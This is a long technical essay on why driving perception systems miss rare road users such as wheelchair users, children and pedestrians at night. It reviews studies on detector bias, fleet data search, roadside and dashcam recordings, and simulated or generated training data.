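A person who has never driven past a wheelchair user can still recognize one because they have seen wheelchairs elsewhere. Developers hope the same will be true of models pretrained on internet images, which might need only a few driving examples. Liu and Feng consider such models promising and point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours.

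*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea most directly. Its system uses OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. A user types "a wheelchair", and OWLv2 draws boxes around whatever matches. A second pretrained model estimates distances in the image, and a trained network combines both outputs with lidar. When the researchers replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on nuImages, the score on rare classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the score on common classes barely changed. The replacement was also an older design, so the difference in training data may not explain the whole drop.

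The system also helped on recordings made mostly on US highways, where pedestrians themselves are rare. It raised average precision from 58.4 with lidar alone to 68.7 for people, and from 86.7 to 87.2 for vehicles.

These results support the idea that pretraining can replace some driving examples. A conventional detector can also work: in Ma and colleagues' late-fusion system, Co-DINO led to a rare-class score of 29.2, against 26.0 for the open-vocabulary GroundingDINO. But a score below 30 is still far from the 80 that both FOMO-3D and late fusion reach on common classes. Part of the shortfall for children comes from confusion with other pedestrians. When Yang and colleagues stopped penalizing "child" boxes that lay on other kinds of pedestrian, the score for children doubled to 59.2.

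These numbers do not include a separate result for wheelchair users, because they do not have their own class among the 18. Yang and colleagues searched for "a scooter" and "a wheelchair" under one heading, personal mobility. Their list of phrases can also be incomplete, just as requirements can, because someone has to think to include wheelchairs. A general phrase such as "a person" might still catch many wheelchair users. OWLv2 produced so many false detections for barriers and debris that the researchers left out those phrases.

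Some things are also much rarer than others in internet images, and Ma and colleagues warn that pretrained models inherit the biases of their training data. Photographs of wheelchair users are probably easy to find online, but few will show the person at night, half hidden by a van and seen from the height of a car's camera.

General vision-language models had more trouble with the position of objects than with their names. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could identify the kind of object at a given location around the car. Two general models, both trained further on driving questions, answered correctly 28% and 37% of the time, while a model built on features from a driving network reached 92%. The researchers attribute the general models' low scores to a poor understanding of three-dimensional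 space, so the test does not show whether those models would recognize a wheelchair in a picture. Newer models may do better.

Speed is a more immediate obstacle. OWLv2 takes 0.83 seconds for each half of a camera image, and the distance model takes 1.6 seconds for each whole image. Processing one image from each of the six nuScenes cameras in turn would take about 20 seconds, but a car needs a result within a fraction of a second. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend their system for labeling recordings offline and suggest training smaller models to imitate the large ones.

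*SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tried a version of this with a camera-only detector, training it to match the judgments of CLIP, a model that had learned from images and their captions. The detector takes only about 9% longer to run than the original, but its score on rare classes rose only from 3.2 to 6.0, and its score on common classes fell from 53.3 to 50.9. With a larger pretrained image network inside the detector, the scores were 20.8 on rare classes and 62.1 on common ones. The paper does not report results for the larger network without this training method, so most of that improvement may come from the network itself.

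## Which pedestrians detectors miss, and why

The low nuScenes scores for children combine two errors: calling a child an adult and not detecting the child at all. To measure the second error alone, researchers give a detector the single label "person" and count how many people it misses in each group. Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight published detectors this way in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), then heavily revised the results and published them in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the revised version, the detectors missed children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults, and women 1.19 points more often than men. The miss rates for light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians differed by 0.44 points.

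The test images came from CityPersons, from a day set and a night set of EuroCity Persons, and from BDD100K, which covers New York and the San Francisco area. Two annotators labeled 20,115 people by age and 16,070 by gender, including only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. A person counted as found if the detector's box overlapped the annotators' box by more than 50%. All eight are research detectors that work from single camera images, so the results do not apply directly to a production car, which also has other sensors and captures each person in many frames.

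### Children

On average, the detectors missed about 44% of the 591 children and 24% of the adults. The table gives each detector's revised results, which use a random four-fifths of the adults. The first four detectors recognize many kinds of object, while the last four specialize in pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
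| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

A small gap between child and adult miss rates is a poor reason to choose a detector. CSP has the smallest gap, but it misses half of all children. Faster R-CNN misses children five times as often as adults but still detects more children than any other detector in the table. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) reports the same problem. The best detector in that test missed children almost twice as often as adults but detected more children than the runner-up.

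Brandão compared 33 older methods, only two of them deep networks, on 589 people in a set of urban photographs called INRIA. Miss rates were higher for children than for adults with 27 of the 33 methods, including all of the best 24. The gap averaged 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 among the best 24. Only about 41 of the people (7%) were children, and all 33 methods were tested on the same ones. The agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a few children who were unusually hard to detect could have raised the miss rate for every method.

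Small samples also limit Li and colleagues' findings on weather. The average age gap across all eight detectors was nearly the same in rain (21.6 points) as otherwise (21.3), although three of the four specialized detectors no longer showed a statistically significant gap in rain. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contain only 20 children, too few to establish even a 20-point gap. The night images contain 68 children, so a miss rate measured on them is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

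### Women at night

By day, the four specialized detectors missed women and men about equally often. At night, three of them missed women 5 to 6 percentage points more often than men. ALFNet, for example, missed 63.4% of women and 57.3% of men. The fourth detector, MGAN, had a gap of 0.2 points. These figures come from the 2023 version of the paper, but the revised version also reports larger gender gaps at night than by day. Brandão had found a gender gap of about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

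A shortage of women in the recordings probably does not explain the gap, since women make up 45% of the people labeled by gender in the test images. Height does not explain it either, because it would affect detection by day as well. Clothing might, but Li and colleagues did not label it.

The training data may instead be short of night scenes. ALFNet missed 27% of adults by day and 65% at night. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN were trained on CityPersons. That dataset contains only daytime images. A network trained without night images may detect some outlines and fabrics better than others in the dark, and so miss one group more often than another even if both were well represented in the daytime images.

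### Skin tone

The claim in the 2023 paper's title rested on a skin-tone gap of 7.52 percentage points, nearly all of which came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. For the other six detectors, the gap averaged 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 306 of the 789 dark-skinned pedestrians in the test (38.78%), compared with 8% and 11% of light-skinned ones. Two detectors of different design are unlikely to miss exactly the same number, so the first version of the paper probably contained a processing error. In the revised results, neither detector misses more than about 5% of dark-skinned people at any level of image contrast. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) still cite the older finding in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* as evidence that detectors miss people with darker skin more often.

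An earlier study had also reported a gap. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted pedestrians in BDD100K by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types. They compared types 1–3 with types 4–6, using eight versions of two detectors, and scored average precision under different rules for how closely a box had to match. The measure of closeness is

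overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |

If a detector draws a box of the right size but a fifth of its width too far to the left, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%, which counts as correct under the looser rule and as an error under the stricter one. Wilson and colleagues' detectors thus found people in both groups about equally often but drew less accurate boxes around those with darker skin. Li and colleagues required an overlap of 50%, so the two studies largely agree when the same rule is applied. An inaccurate box can still distort a car's estimate of where someone is, but it is less dangerous than missing the person.

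Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues had 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, and they put the possible error at 8 points for the lighter-skinned group and 17 for the darker-skinned group. They calculated that confirming a gap of 5 points would require about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. The gap appeared in all eight versions, but all eight were tested on the same 100 people with darker skin.

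Carried objects may also have affected the boxes. BDD100K's annotators often included an umbrella or suitcase in a person's box, while COCO, the general image collection used to train the eight versions, labels such objects separately. A detector trained on COCO could therefore lose points under the strict rule for leaving out someone's luggage. For one detector, the gap under that rule was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K. This fits the explanation, but the difference of about 3 points is well within the margin of error.

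Wilson and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because dark-skinned pedestrians appeared in harder scenes. When they excluded partly hidden people, the average gap under the strict rule rose slightly, to 12.5 points. The detector trained on BDD100K had a gap of 5.5 points in daytime images, close to its overall gap. At night it drew better boxes around people with darker skin, but the night images included only 15 of them.

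Both studies left out distant pedestrians, for whom skin tone might matter most. Wilson and colleagues kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, for example 200 pixels tall and 50 wide, because their annotators could not agree on the skin tone of smaller figures. Li and colleagues reused skin-tone labels from the same project. The results therefore apply to people near the car and provide little evidence about a dark-skinned person far down an unlit street.

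### Posture and clothing

Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at how people stand and which way they face. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with software that worked out each person's posture from marked joints such as knees and elbows. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average, with these differences:

| Missed more often | Missed less often | Difference in points |
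|---|---|---|
| Legs together (38.9% of people) | Legs apart or a knee bent (61.1%) | 6.8 |
| Arms straight (74.7%) | An elbow sharply bent (25.3%) | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side (31.3%) | Seen from behind (30.1%) | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side (31.3%) | Seen from the front (38.6%) | 3.0 |

The detectors did worse on people standing with their legs together, who may be waiting at the curb, and on people seen from the side, who are often crossing in front of the car. A car particularly needs to notice both groups.

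They also missed more people whose legs were out of sight. On average, a hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, a hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder by 12.2, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 4.7. This would fit a network that relies on legs to recognize pedestrians, which would endanger wheelchair users and children behind parked cars. However, the figures are not fully comparable, because hidden ankles often mean that a car or wall covers much more of the body, whereas eyes also count as hidden when a person faces away with the whole body in view.

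None of these studies recorded what people wore. The evidence on clothing is a footnote by Koopman about an early perception system his team examined, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow. The developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people wear yellow raincoats and safety vests. Koopman explains in his essay that if the training set contains yellow signs but no people in yellow, the system may learn to classify anything yellow as a road sign.

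He gives no miss rates and does not say whether new recordings fixed the problem. Still, few other cases point so clearly to the training data. Bright yellow stands out from almost any background, which should help a camera as much as a driver, so it is hard to see why a person wearing it would be inherently difficult to detect. The failure would also affect road workers, who wear the color for protection and spend their days next to traffic.

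### Scarce examples or a harder task

Detectors miss children more often than adults, but the size of that gap isn't enough to identify its cause, because children are both scarce in the data and small. Brandão considered both explanations. The sample came from a French institute, and children made up only 7% of it, while people under 15 made up 18% of the French population. Children also fill smaller bounding boxes, and they run, crouch and bend down more than adults do.

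The effect of size follows from the geometry of a camera. With *H* for a person's height, *d* for the distance and *f* for the focal length in pixels,

height in the image = *f* × *H* / *d*

If the focal length *f* is 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 meters tall is 57 pixels tall in the image at a distance of 30 meters, and a child 1.1 meters tall is 37 pixels. The child reaches 57 pixels only at 19 meters. A car at 50 km/h takes about 0.8 seconds to travel those 11 meters, so a detector that needs 57 pixels will detect the child 0.8 seconds later than the adult, regardless of how many children were in its training data.

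Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. They found that children tend to have smaller boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes than detected ones. An invented example shows how size alone could produce a gap as large as many of those they measured:

| Size in the image | Share of children | Share of adults | Miss rate for either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75% | 35% | 50% |
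| Large | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Here the detector misses 40% of children and 24% of adults, although it treats a child and an adult of the same size identically. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same size, so their explanation is plausible but untested. The gap remained when they repeated the test with as few as 20% of the adults. But this doesn't show whether scarcity in the training data contributes to the gap, because they removed adults only from the test images, and removing adults at random should barely change the miss rate for those who remain.

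The study excludes pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall. With the camera above, an adult at 25 meters is 68 pixels tall, but a child at the same distance is only 44 and is left out. The test therefore omits many of the smallest children, and the detection gap between children and adults at the same distance may be wider than 20 points.

A dark coat at night presents a similar difficulty. Every pixel contains some random noise, and a figure stands out only if its brightness differs enough from the background. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel,

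signal-to-noise ratio = (brightness difference / noise per pixel) × √(number of pixels)

At equal distance, the child covers 42% as many pixels as the adult, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio to 65% of the adult's. If the child's coat also contrasts only half as much with the road, the ratio drops to 32%. When the ratio is too low, the image doesn't contain enough information to detect the child. More training examples can't supply that information, but brighter headlights or a lidar can add it to what the system senses.

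Li and colleagues' measurements do not suggest that low contrast is the main reason detectors miss children, since the age gap was 18 to 21 points at low, medium and high contrast. But they measured the contrast of the whole image. A night scene with bright headlights has high contrast overall, even if a child in a dark coat is invisible at the edge of it.

Scarcity seems a weak explanation for why detectors miss some postures more than others. People with straight arms are three times as common as people with a bent elbow, yet the detectors missed them more often. The detectors also did best on views from behind, the rarest of the three viewing angles. More likely, some postures give a more distinctive outline, while a person standing straight with arms down may resemble a post. Size does not explain these gaps, because each stayed in the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded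 figures shorter than 110 pixels. However, their counts of each posture and view come from the test images, and the detectors were trained on other datasets, where the proportions may differ.

Moderate scarcity in the training data does not always do harm. The BDD100K training images contain about 3.5 times as many labeled people with lighter skin as with darker skin. A detector trained on them still scored 90.2 and 89.9 on the two groups when Wilson and colleagues required an overlap of 50%. Skin usually covers a small part of a clothed pedestrian, so most of what the network learns from one group should apply to the other. Much less may apply to wheelchair users, because their outlines differ from those of other pedestrians.

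### Experiments that could separate the causes

A researcher could compare each child with an adult who has the same height in the image, the same lighting and as much of the body in view. Any remaining gap in detection rates would have to come from something else, such as posture or a lack of training examples. Matching by distance would leave the size difference in place, so it would show how much more danger a child faces but not why.

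*ICON²* (2023) offers a method meant to tell whether a detector does worse on a group or whether the group appears in harder scenes. The paper applies it to the income of the neighborhoods where people were recorded, not to age or skin tone. Controlling for size, occlusion, weather and time of day explained little of the gap for pedestrians. Such controls might also explain little of the gap for children, in which case Li and colleagues' explanation would be wrong.

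Even when a child and an adult are both 57 pixels tall in an image, the child is closer to the car, and on a flat road the child's feet appear lower in the image. A network trained almost entirely on adults may have learned to expect small figures near the horizon, and could then reject the child for being in the wrong place. More recordings of children might well correct this error.

A researcher could test directly whether detectors miss children more often than adults because the training data contains too few children. The researcher would train the same network on images of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 children, counting individual children rather than bounding boxes, and measure the miss rate for children each time, with everything else fixed. If the miss rate falls to the adult level, scarce data was the cause. If it levels off well above that, the rest of the gap probably comes from size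 or posture.

None of these studies ran that experiment, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues came close for posture. They trained YOLOv12-S, a small general detector, for another 25 passes on CityPersons. The table shows the gaps before and after this training, at a confidence threshold of 0.75.

| Gap in miss rate, in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with apart or bent | 12.6 | 6.8 |
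| Arms straight, compared with an elbow bent | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Side view, compared with front view | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Side view, compared with back view | 7.7 | 11.5 |

The network's design stayed the same, so the additional training must have caused the changes. It nearly halved two of the gaps and widened the other two by about half. Training data evidently affects how well detectors find pedestrians in different postures, even though they don't find the most common postures most reliably. Overall, the detector improved, missing 57% of pedestrians instead of 62%.

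Wilson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of having few examples of a group from the effect of that group's low weight in the training loss. When they tripled the weight of dark-skinned pedestrians, the gap under the strict rule narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points and both groups' scores rose, so low weight seems to explain little of the gap. But the smaller group had only 100 people, so the test could easily have missed a larger effect.

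A simulator allows a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can place two figures on the same spot in the same light and vary a single attribute. Pathiraja and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test DETR, a detector trained on COCO, as they increased the fog in steps from none to full. They found that skin tone and body size affected detection, and that the effect depended on the fog, the distance and the mix of people in the scene. But they had only ten types of figure to cover gender, skin tone and body size, so two figures that differ in skin tone may also differ in clothes or build, making it hard to isolate the effect of skin tone.

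A simulator with enough human figures could test both causes at once. A researcher would train one network on many simulated children and another on few, then show both networks the same child at the same distance, once in a dark coat and once in a yellow one. A difference between the networks would measure the effect of scarce examples, and any misses that remained in the better-trained network would show how much harder a small or dark figure is to detect. The researcher would still need to check the result on photographs, because a network can learn to recognize simulated children by details that real children lack.

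## Finding and making more examples of rare events

A company whose detector misses wheelchair users can search its own recordings for more examples, use recordings that others have made, or create artificial examples. Searching is the natural first step, because a large fleet has probably driven past many wheelchair users whom nobody has labeled.

### Searching a fleet's recordings

The search is a loop that the company repeats for each weakness it discovers:

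1. Every car holds the last few seconds of sensor data in memory and saves them when a trigger fires, such as hard braking. Engineers can also send the fleet a new trigger, for example a small program that looks for large wheels beside a seated person.
2. In the data center, a search model scores each saved image by how well it matches a request such as "a person in a wheelchair", and sorts the images by score.
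3. Annotators work down the sorted list, discard the wrong results and draw boxes around the wheelchair users.
4. Developers add these images to the training set, retrain the detector and test it again on all kinds of pedestrians.
5. The cars receive the new detector, and its uncertain detections trigger the next round of recordings.

This is a form of active learning, in which a model's output helps determine what people label next. It saves a lot of labeling. Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, cite a finding that training on a well-chosen part of the data can work about as well as training on all of it. They also consider large-scale data collection from customers' cars infeasible without a filter that recognizes the wanted objects.

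The search model in step 2 is often a vision-language model such as CLIP. It turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and a phrase into another list of the same length. With *a* for the image's list and *b* for the phrase's, the search ranks images by

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for their size. Training pushes matching images and phrases toward a high similarity. A company can compute the lists for its images once and reuse them for every request. Embacher and colleagues searched about 79,000 images this way in 5.55 seconds, and in 0.28 seconds with an index. A search with the open-vocabulary detector GroundingDINO took more than 20 hours, because the detector has to process each image together with each new phrase.

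### How many rare people a search finds

To measure how many wheelchair users a search overlooks, someone first has to find them all by hand. Embacher and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, had annotators inspect all 423,798 images in a collection drawn from eleven public data sets, including nuScenes and BDD100K. They spent more than a minute per image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total, and labeled 90 classes that are rare in traffic. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

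The researchers then searched the remaining images for each class, using either a written description or five example images. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is also used to score detectors. A ranking in which every 18th image is correct scores 5.6%.

| Search method | Average of 90 classes | People with sticks or crutches | Wheelchairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with the best model (NARADIO) | 14.27% | 16.56% | 5.65% |
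| Five example images, with the same model | 8.31% | 0.55% | 8.67% |
| Text, with the detector GroundingDINO | 5.25% | 1.07% | 2.31% |

Even a ranked list with a low score can save reviewers a lot of work. If a class appears in 250 of 344,966 images, a reviewer checking them in random order would need to look at about 138,000 to find 100 examples. With a list that scores 5.65%, about 1,800 would be enough if the correct images were spread evenly down the list.

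A search for rare objects will probably find the easy examples first. When Embacher and colleagues tested BLIP2, a vision-language model, it scored 13.51% on the largest third of the objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. A company that searches for wheelchairs and labels only the top results will therefore collect mostly large, clear ones close to the camera. Those are worth having, but a detector is more likely to miss distant wheelchairs.

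Searching by example failed for people with sticks or crutches, with none of the eight models tested reaching 1%. A crutch covers few pixels, so the five example images may have led the models to search mainly for a person on a street. The class also mixes injured people on crutches with hikers and blind people with canes, who look different from one another. Written requests led to other errors. A search for cows returned traffic signs with a picture of a cow, and a search for fog returned images taken through a dirty windshield.

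Labels from one search can improve the next. After Embacher and colleagues trained BLIP2 further on their labeled images, its average score for text searches rose from 9.14% to 12.06%. They had not tuned the training, so a company could probably do better for the few classes it cares about.

### People a search cannot find

A search that relies on the detector's own labels misses the examples the detector failed to recognize. Suppose a fleet's recordings contain 1,000 wheelchair users and the detector labels 700 of them. The search can find at most those 700. Training on them mostly reinforces what the detector already does well, and the other 300 stay unlabeled in the archive.

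A separate search model helps if it makes different mistakes from the detector. If it finds 60% of wheelchair users regardless of whether the detector found them, it will return 180 of the 300 that the detector missed. In practice it will probably return fewer, since any model that uses camera images has difficulty with a small figure in the dark. Embacher and colleagues warn that filtering a data set in advance can exclude exactly the challenging cases, and that restoring them later would mean labeling the discarded scenes again.

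Developers can also look for contradictions between sensors. If lidar shows a solid object where the camera detector finds an empty road, the company can save the clip without knowing what the object is. Developers can also use later frames to find earlier misses. A wheelchair user whom the detector misses at 40 meters may be obvious at 10, and software in the data center can trace the person back to the earlier frames. Neither method finds someone whom all the sensors miss during the whole approach. To find such people, annotators have to look at some randomly chosen frames, as they did for a quarter of nuImages.

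To build *nuReasoning*, a data set of rare driving situations, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut Motional's driving logs, which engineers had already filtered, into 30-second clips. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10, based on the front camera's video. The researchers required that something unusual had changed the car's behavior, for example by making it brake or change lanes. Human experts reviewed every clip rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them. The finished data set has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each.

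This filter avoids part of the circular weakness because Gemini rates the video without relying on the car's detector. But the requirement that the car reacted can reintroduce it. If the car's software was driving and did not detect a wheelchair user, the car would have passed without slowing, and the clip would not qualify. If a human driver braked, the clip would qualify even though the detector had failed. The filter therefore works best on miles driven by a human, and even then it can drop encounters that hardly required the driver to react.

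The 81.72% is the share of selected clips that belonged in the data set. It doesn't measure how many relevant clips the filter missed, because the experts did not review the clips that Gemini rated below 5. Measuring that requires a search of all the data, like the one behind SearchAD. Huang and colleagues want to teach models to make driving decisions, so a clip without a decision is of little use to them, but a wheelchair user waiting on the sidewalk is still a good training example for a pedestrian detector.

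### Recordings from the roadside and from other cars

Fixed cameras can record crashes that a fleet of careful drivers would avoid. Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, used four roadside cameras and lidar on the A9 highway in Munich. They processed 12,290 fifteen-minute videos, recorded over 128 days, that showed 831,969 passing vehicles. Their software detected 3,748 vehicles stopped in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns.

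The published data set contains 48,144 labeled frames from only ten crash sequences, so, like nuScenes, it has many labels from few events. The crashes involve vehicles at highway speed, so a pedestrian detector would learn little from them. A camera above a city intersection would record more encounters with pedestrians, but always from a height and against the same background, as the cameras of Ni and colleagues did.

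Filtering can also miss rare events here. Zimmer and colleagues use two methods to find accidents. The first applies fixed rules to the vehicles' paths and can detect only rear-end collisions. The second, a trained detector, runs only after the rules have flagged something, so other kinds of crashes in the 3,000 hours of video could go undetected.

Dashboard cameras cover far more places than any robotaxi fleet, but a dashcam video has no lidar data and often no accurate position. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) matches the video to Google Street View images of the same street, whose locations are known, to work out where the camera was and how far away things are. It then places the road users and traffic cones in a three-dimensional scene. In a test on nuScenes, the median error in the car's path was within 10 centimeters, although the whole scene may be shifted by 3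 to 9 meters on the map.

Ghosh and colleagues converted 4,375 videos of work zones into 4,244 scenes in 17 US cities. They checked the scenes without human reviewers by having a simulated car repeat each original drive. The source videos contain no incidents that were the driver's fault, so a simulated collision probably means the reconstruction is wrong. About half of the scenes (2,201) scored above the cutoff of 90 out of 100. The researchers acknowledge that a lower score does not prove a scene is wrong. Real drives in a standard set of difficult scenarios average only 85 in the same simulator, so the check may discard accurate but unusual scenes.

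Careful drivers avoid some encounters, so a company's own data lacks them, and so do videos in which no driver is at fault. A collection of the crashes and near misses that dashcam owners upload would add some of these encounters. But it could not show how often any kind of event happens, because people upload what is spectacular.

Staging gives a company more control. Carmakers already test emergency brakes by pulling a soft dummy across a closed track, and they can record those runs for training. Unlike a volunteer, a dummy can safely appear in front of a car that does not slow down. But the same few dummies would appear repeatedly, like the three wheelchairs in PMMA, and a dummy does not hesitate or jump back. Some public data sets already contain staged objects. SearchAD's labeling rules count a dog dummy as a dog if it looks real.

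### Simulated people

A simulator can place a child behind a parked van as often as a developer likes, at any speed and in any light. It also supplies exact labels, because it records which pixels belong to the child even if only the top of the head is visible.

In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to find out which simulated scenes are worth adding to the training data. One person drove a simulated car while seeing only a network's output, an image in which each pixel was colored by the class the network assigned it. A second person saw the normal view and took over when the situation became dangerous. Each takeover saved the previous three seconds as a corner case. The researchers had stopped the network's training early so it would make more mistakes, and collected a corner case every 3.34 kilometers on average.

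The researchers replaced 1,500 ordinary frames in the training set with 1,500 frames from 50 corner cases with pedestrians. For comparison, they made another training set with about as many pedestrian pixels from ordinary scenes. They fully trained a network on each set and tested both networks on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes. The score is the overlap between the pixels the network marks and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect.

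| Training set | Pedestrians in corner cases | All classes in corner cases | Pedestrians in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 0.460 | 0.695 | 0.494 |
| With more ordinary pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.691 | 0.559 |
| With corner cases | 0.568 | 0.717 | 0.538 |

In Kowol and colleagues' results table, adding corner cases raised the pedestrian score by almost 11 points, and adding only ordinary pedestrians raised it by 8. Most of the benefit therefore came from having more pedestrians of any kind, and the dangerous situations in the corner cases added about 3 points. This contradicts the paper's text, where they write that ordinary pedestrians had no positive effect and that corner cases raised the pedestrian score by 2.19%. The 2.19 points are the gain for all classes together.

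In a second round of driving, the two people had to intervene 13 times in 121 kilometers with the original network, 21 times in 163 kilometers with the one trained on more pedestrians, and 11 times in 153 kilometers with the one trained on corner cases. The drivers did not know which network they were using, which makes the comparison fair, but counts this small can differ this much by chance. All training and testing took place in the simulator, so the experiment could not show whether the gain carries over to real streets.

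### From the simulator to real streets

Simulated and real sensor data differ in ways that people easily overlook. Real cameras add noise, blur and glare, and real lidar loses some returns on dark clothing or wet roads. Simulated pedestrians tend to share a few body shapes and ways of walking. These differences add to the covariate shift between training and driving.

Simulated data can also introduce an accidental correlation. Suppose 90% of the wheelchair users in a training set are simulated, but only 10% of the people on foot are. The odds that a person uses a wheelchair are then one ninth as high in the real images as in the whole set. A network that can distinguish real images from simulated ones may learn to treat a real-looking image as evidence against a wheelchair, and every image captured on the road looks real. The developer can prevent this by simulating the same proportion of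 people on foot as of wheelchair users.

In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how simulated training data affects models' performance on real recordings. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, combined 28,130 real samples from nuScenes with 47,553 simulated ones from CARLA. Night drives made up 12% of the real samples and 41% of the simulated ones. The simulated set also included 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as pedestrians crossing without looking for a gap in traffic. Three models then planned the car's path for the next three seconds. The table shows the average distance, in meters, between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

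| Model | Training data | Day | Night | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, an older planner | Real | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| VAD | Real and simulated hard cases | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Plain vision-language model | Real | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Plain vision-language model | Real and simulated hard cases | 0.88 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| RoboTron-Sim | Real | 0.59 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| RoboTron-Sim | Real and simulated ordinary driving | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
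| RoboTron-Sim | Real and simulated hard cases | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Adding simulated hard cases to the training data cut RoboTron-Sim's error at night by 42%. The share of its planned night-time paths that would have hit something fell from 2.71% to 1.56%. Simulated driving with the same mix of conditions as nuScenes helped less, which supports focusing simulation on what the real data lacks. A model trained on the simulated hard cases and about a fifth of the real recordings matched one trained on all the real recordings alone.

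The improvement looks smaller when RoboTron-Sim is compared with VAD, an older planner. With real data alone, RoboTron-Sim did much worse at night than VAD, so it had more room to improve. With simulated data added, its error fell to 0.81 meters, 14% below the 0.94 meters that VAD achieved without any simulated data.

VAD and the plain model gained almost nothing at night from the same simulated scenes, which shows the gap between simulation and reality. RoboTron-Sim adds two things to the plain model: a line of text stating which city an image comes from and whether it is real or simulated, and a small network that supplies the position and optics of each camera. At night these additions did not help with real data alone, but they cut the error from 1.31 to 0.81 meters when the training set included simulated data. The simulated cameras sat in different places from the real ones, and a model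 without that information will misjudge where things are. Part of the gap may therefore have little to do with how realistic skin or clothing looks.

Xiao and colleagues measured planned paths and did not count the pedestrians a model missed. A model can plan better at night because it has learned to follow a dark road, without getting better at recognizing people. The scenes are also recordings, so nobody in them steps back or stops in response to the model's plan. The researchers chose the 13 kinds of dangerous event themselves, and there may be many thousands of kinds on the road.

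### Pasted and generated people

A developer can insert a person into a real recording instead of simulating the whole street. The software takes a wheelchair user from another recording, or a three-dimensional model of one, and scales the figure to the chosen distance. It then matches the scene's lighting, adds a shadow, and hides any part of the figure that a parked car would cover. If the car has lidar, the software must also add the points that the figure would produce and remove those from the road behind it.

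The background stays real, but the edges of the inserted figure may show that it was added. If every inserted person uses a wheelchair, a network can learn to recognize the edges instead of the wheelchair. Inserting people on foot by the same method makes that shortcut useless. Inserting the same 12 wheelchair users into 10,000 streets adds new backgrounds, distances and lighting, but no new wheelchairs. This lack of new examples may be one reason why Ma and colleagues found no significant gain for strollers from pasting and oversampling.

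A generative world model is a network that has learned from video how scenes continue. It can create a whole scene as new video, in response to a written request or the movements of a simulated car. Wayve presented a world model for driving, GAIA-2, in 2025, and Nvidia released a family of world models called Cosmos. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera and lidar data. Waymo's example simulations include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

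Waymo can also start a simulation from a real event and have the model generate the rest. This could help with the encounters that careful drivers prevent. For example, engineers could replay a drive in which a car approaches a restless child at the curb, but have the simulated car keep its speed where the real driver slowed down. The model would then have to predict the child's next movements, and it may do so poorly if its training videos also show mostly cars that slow down.

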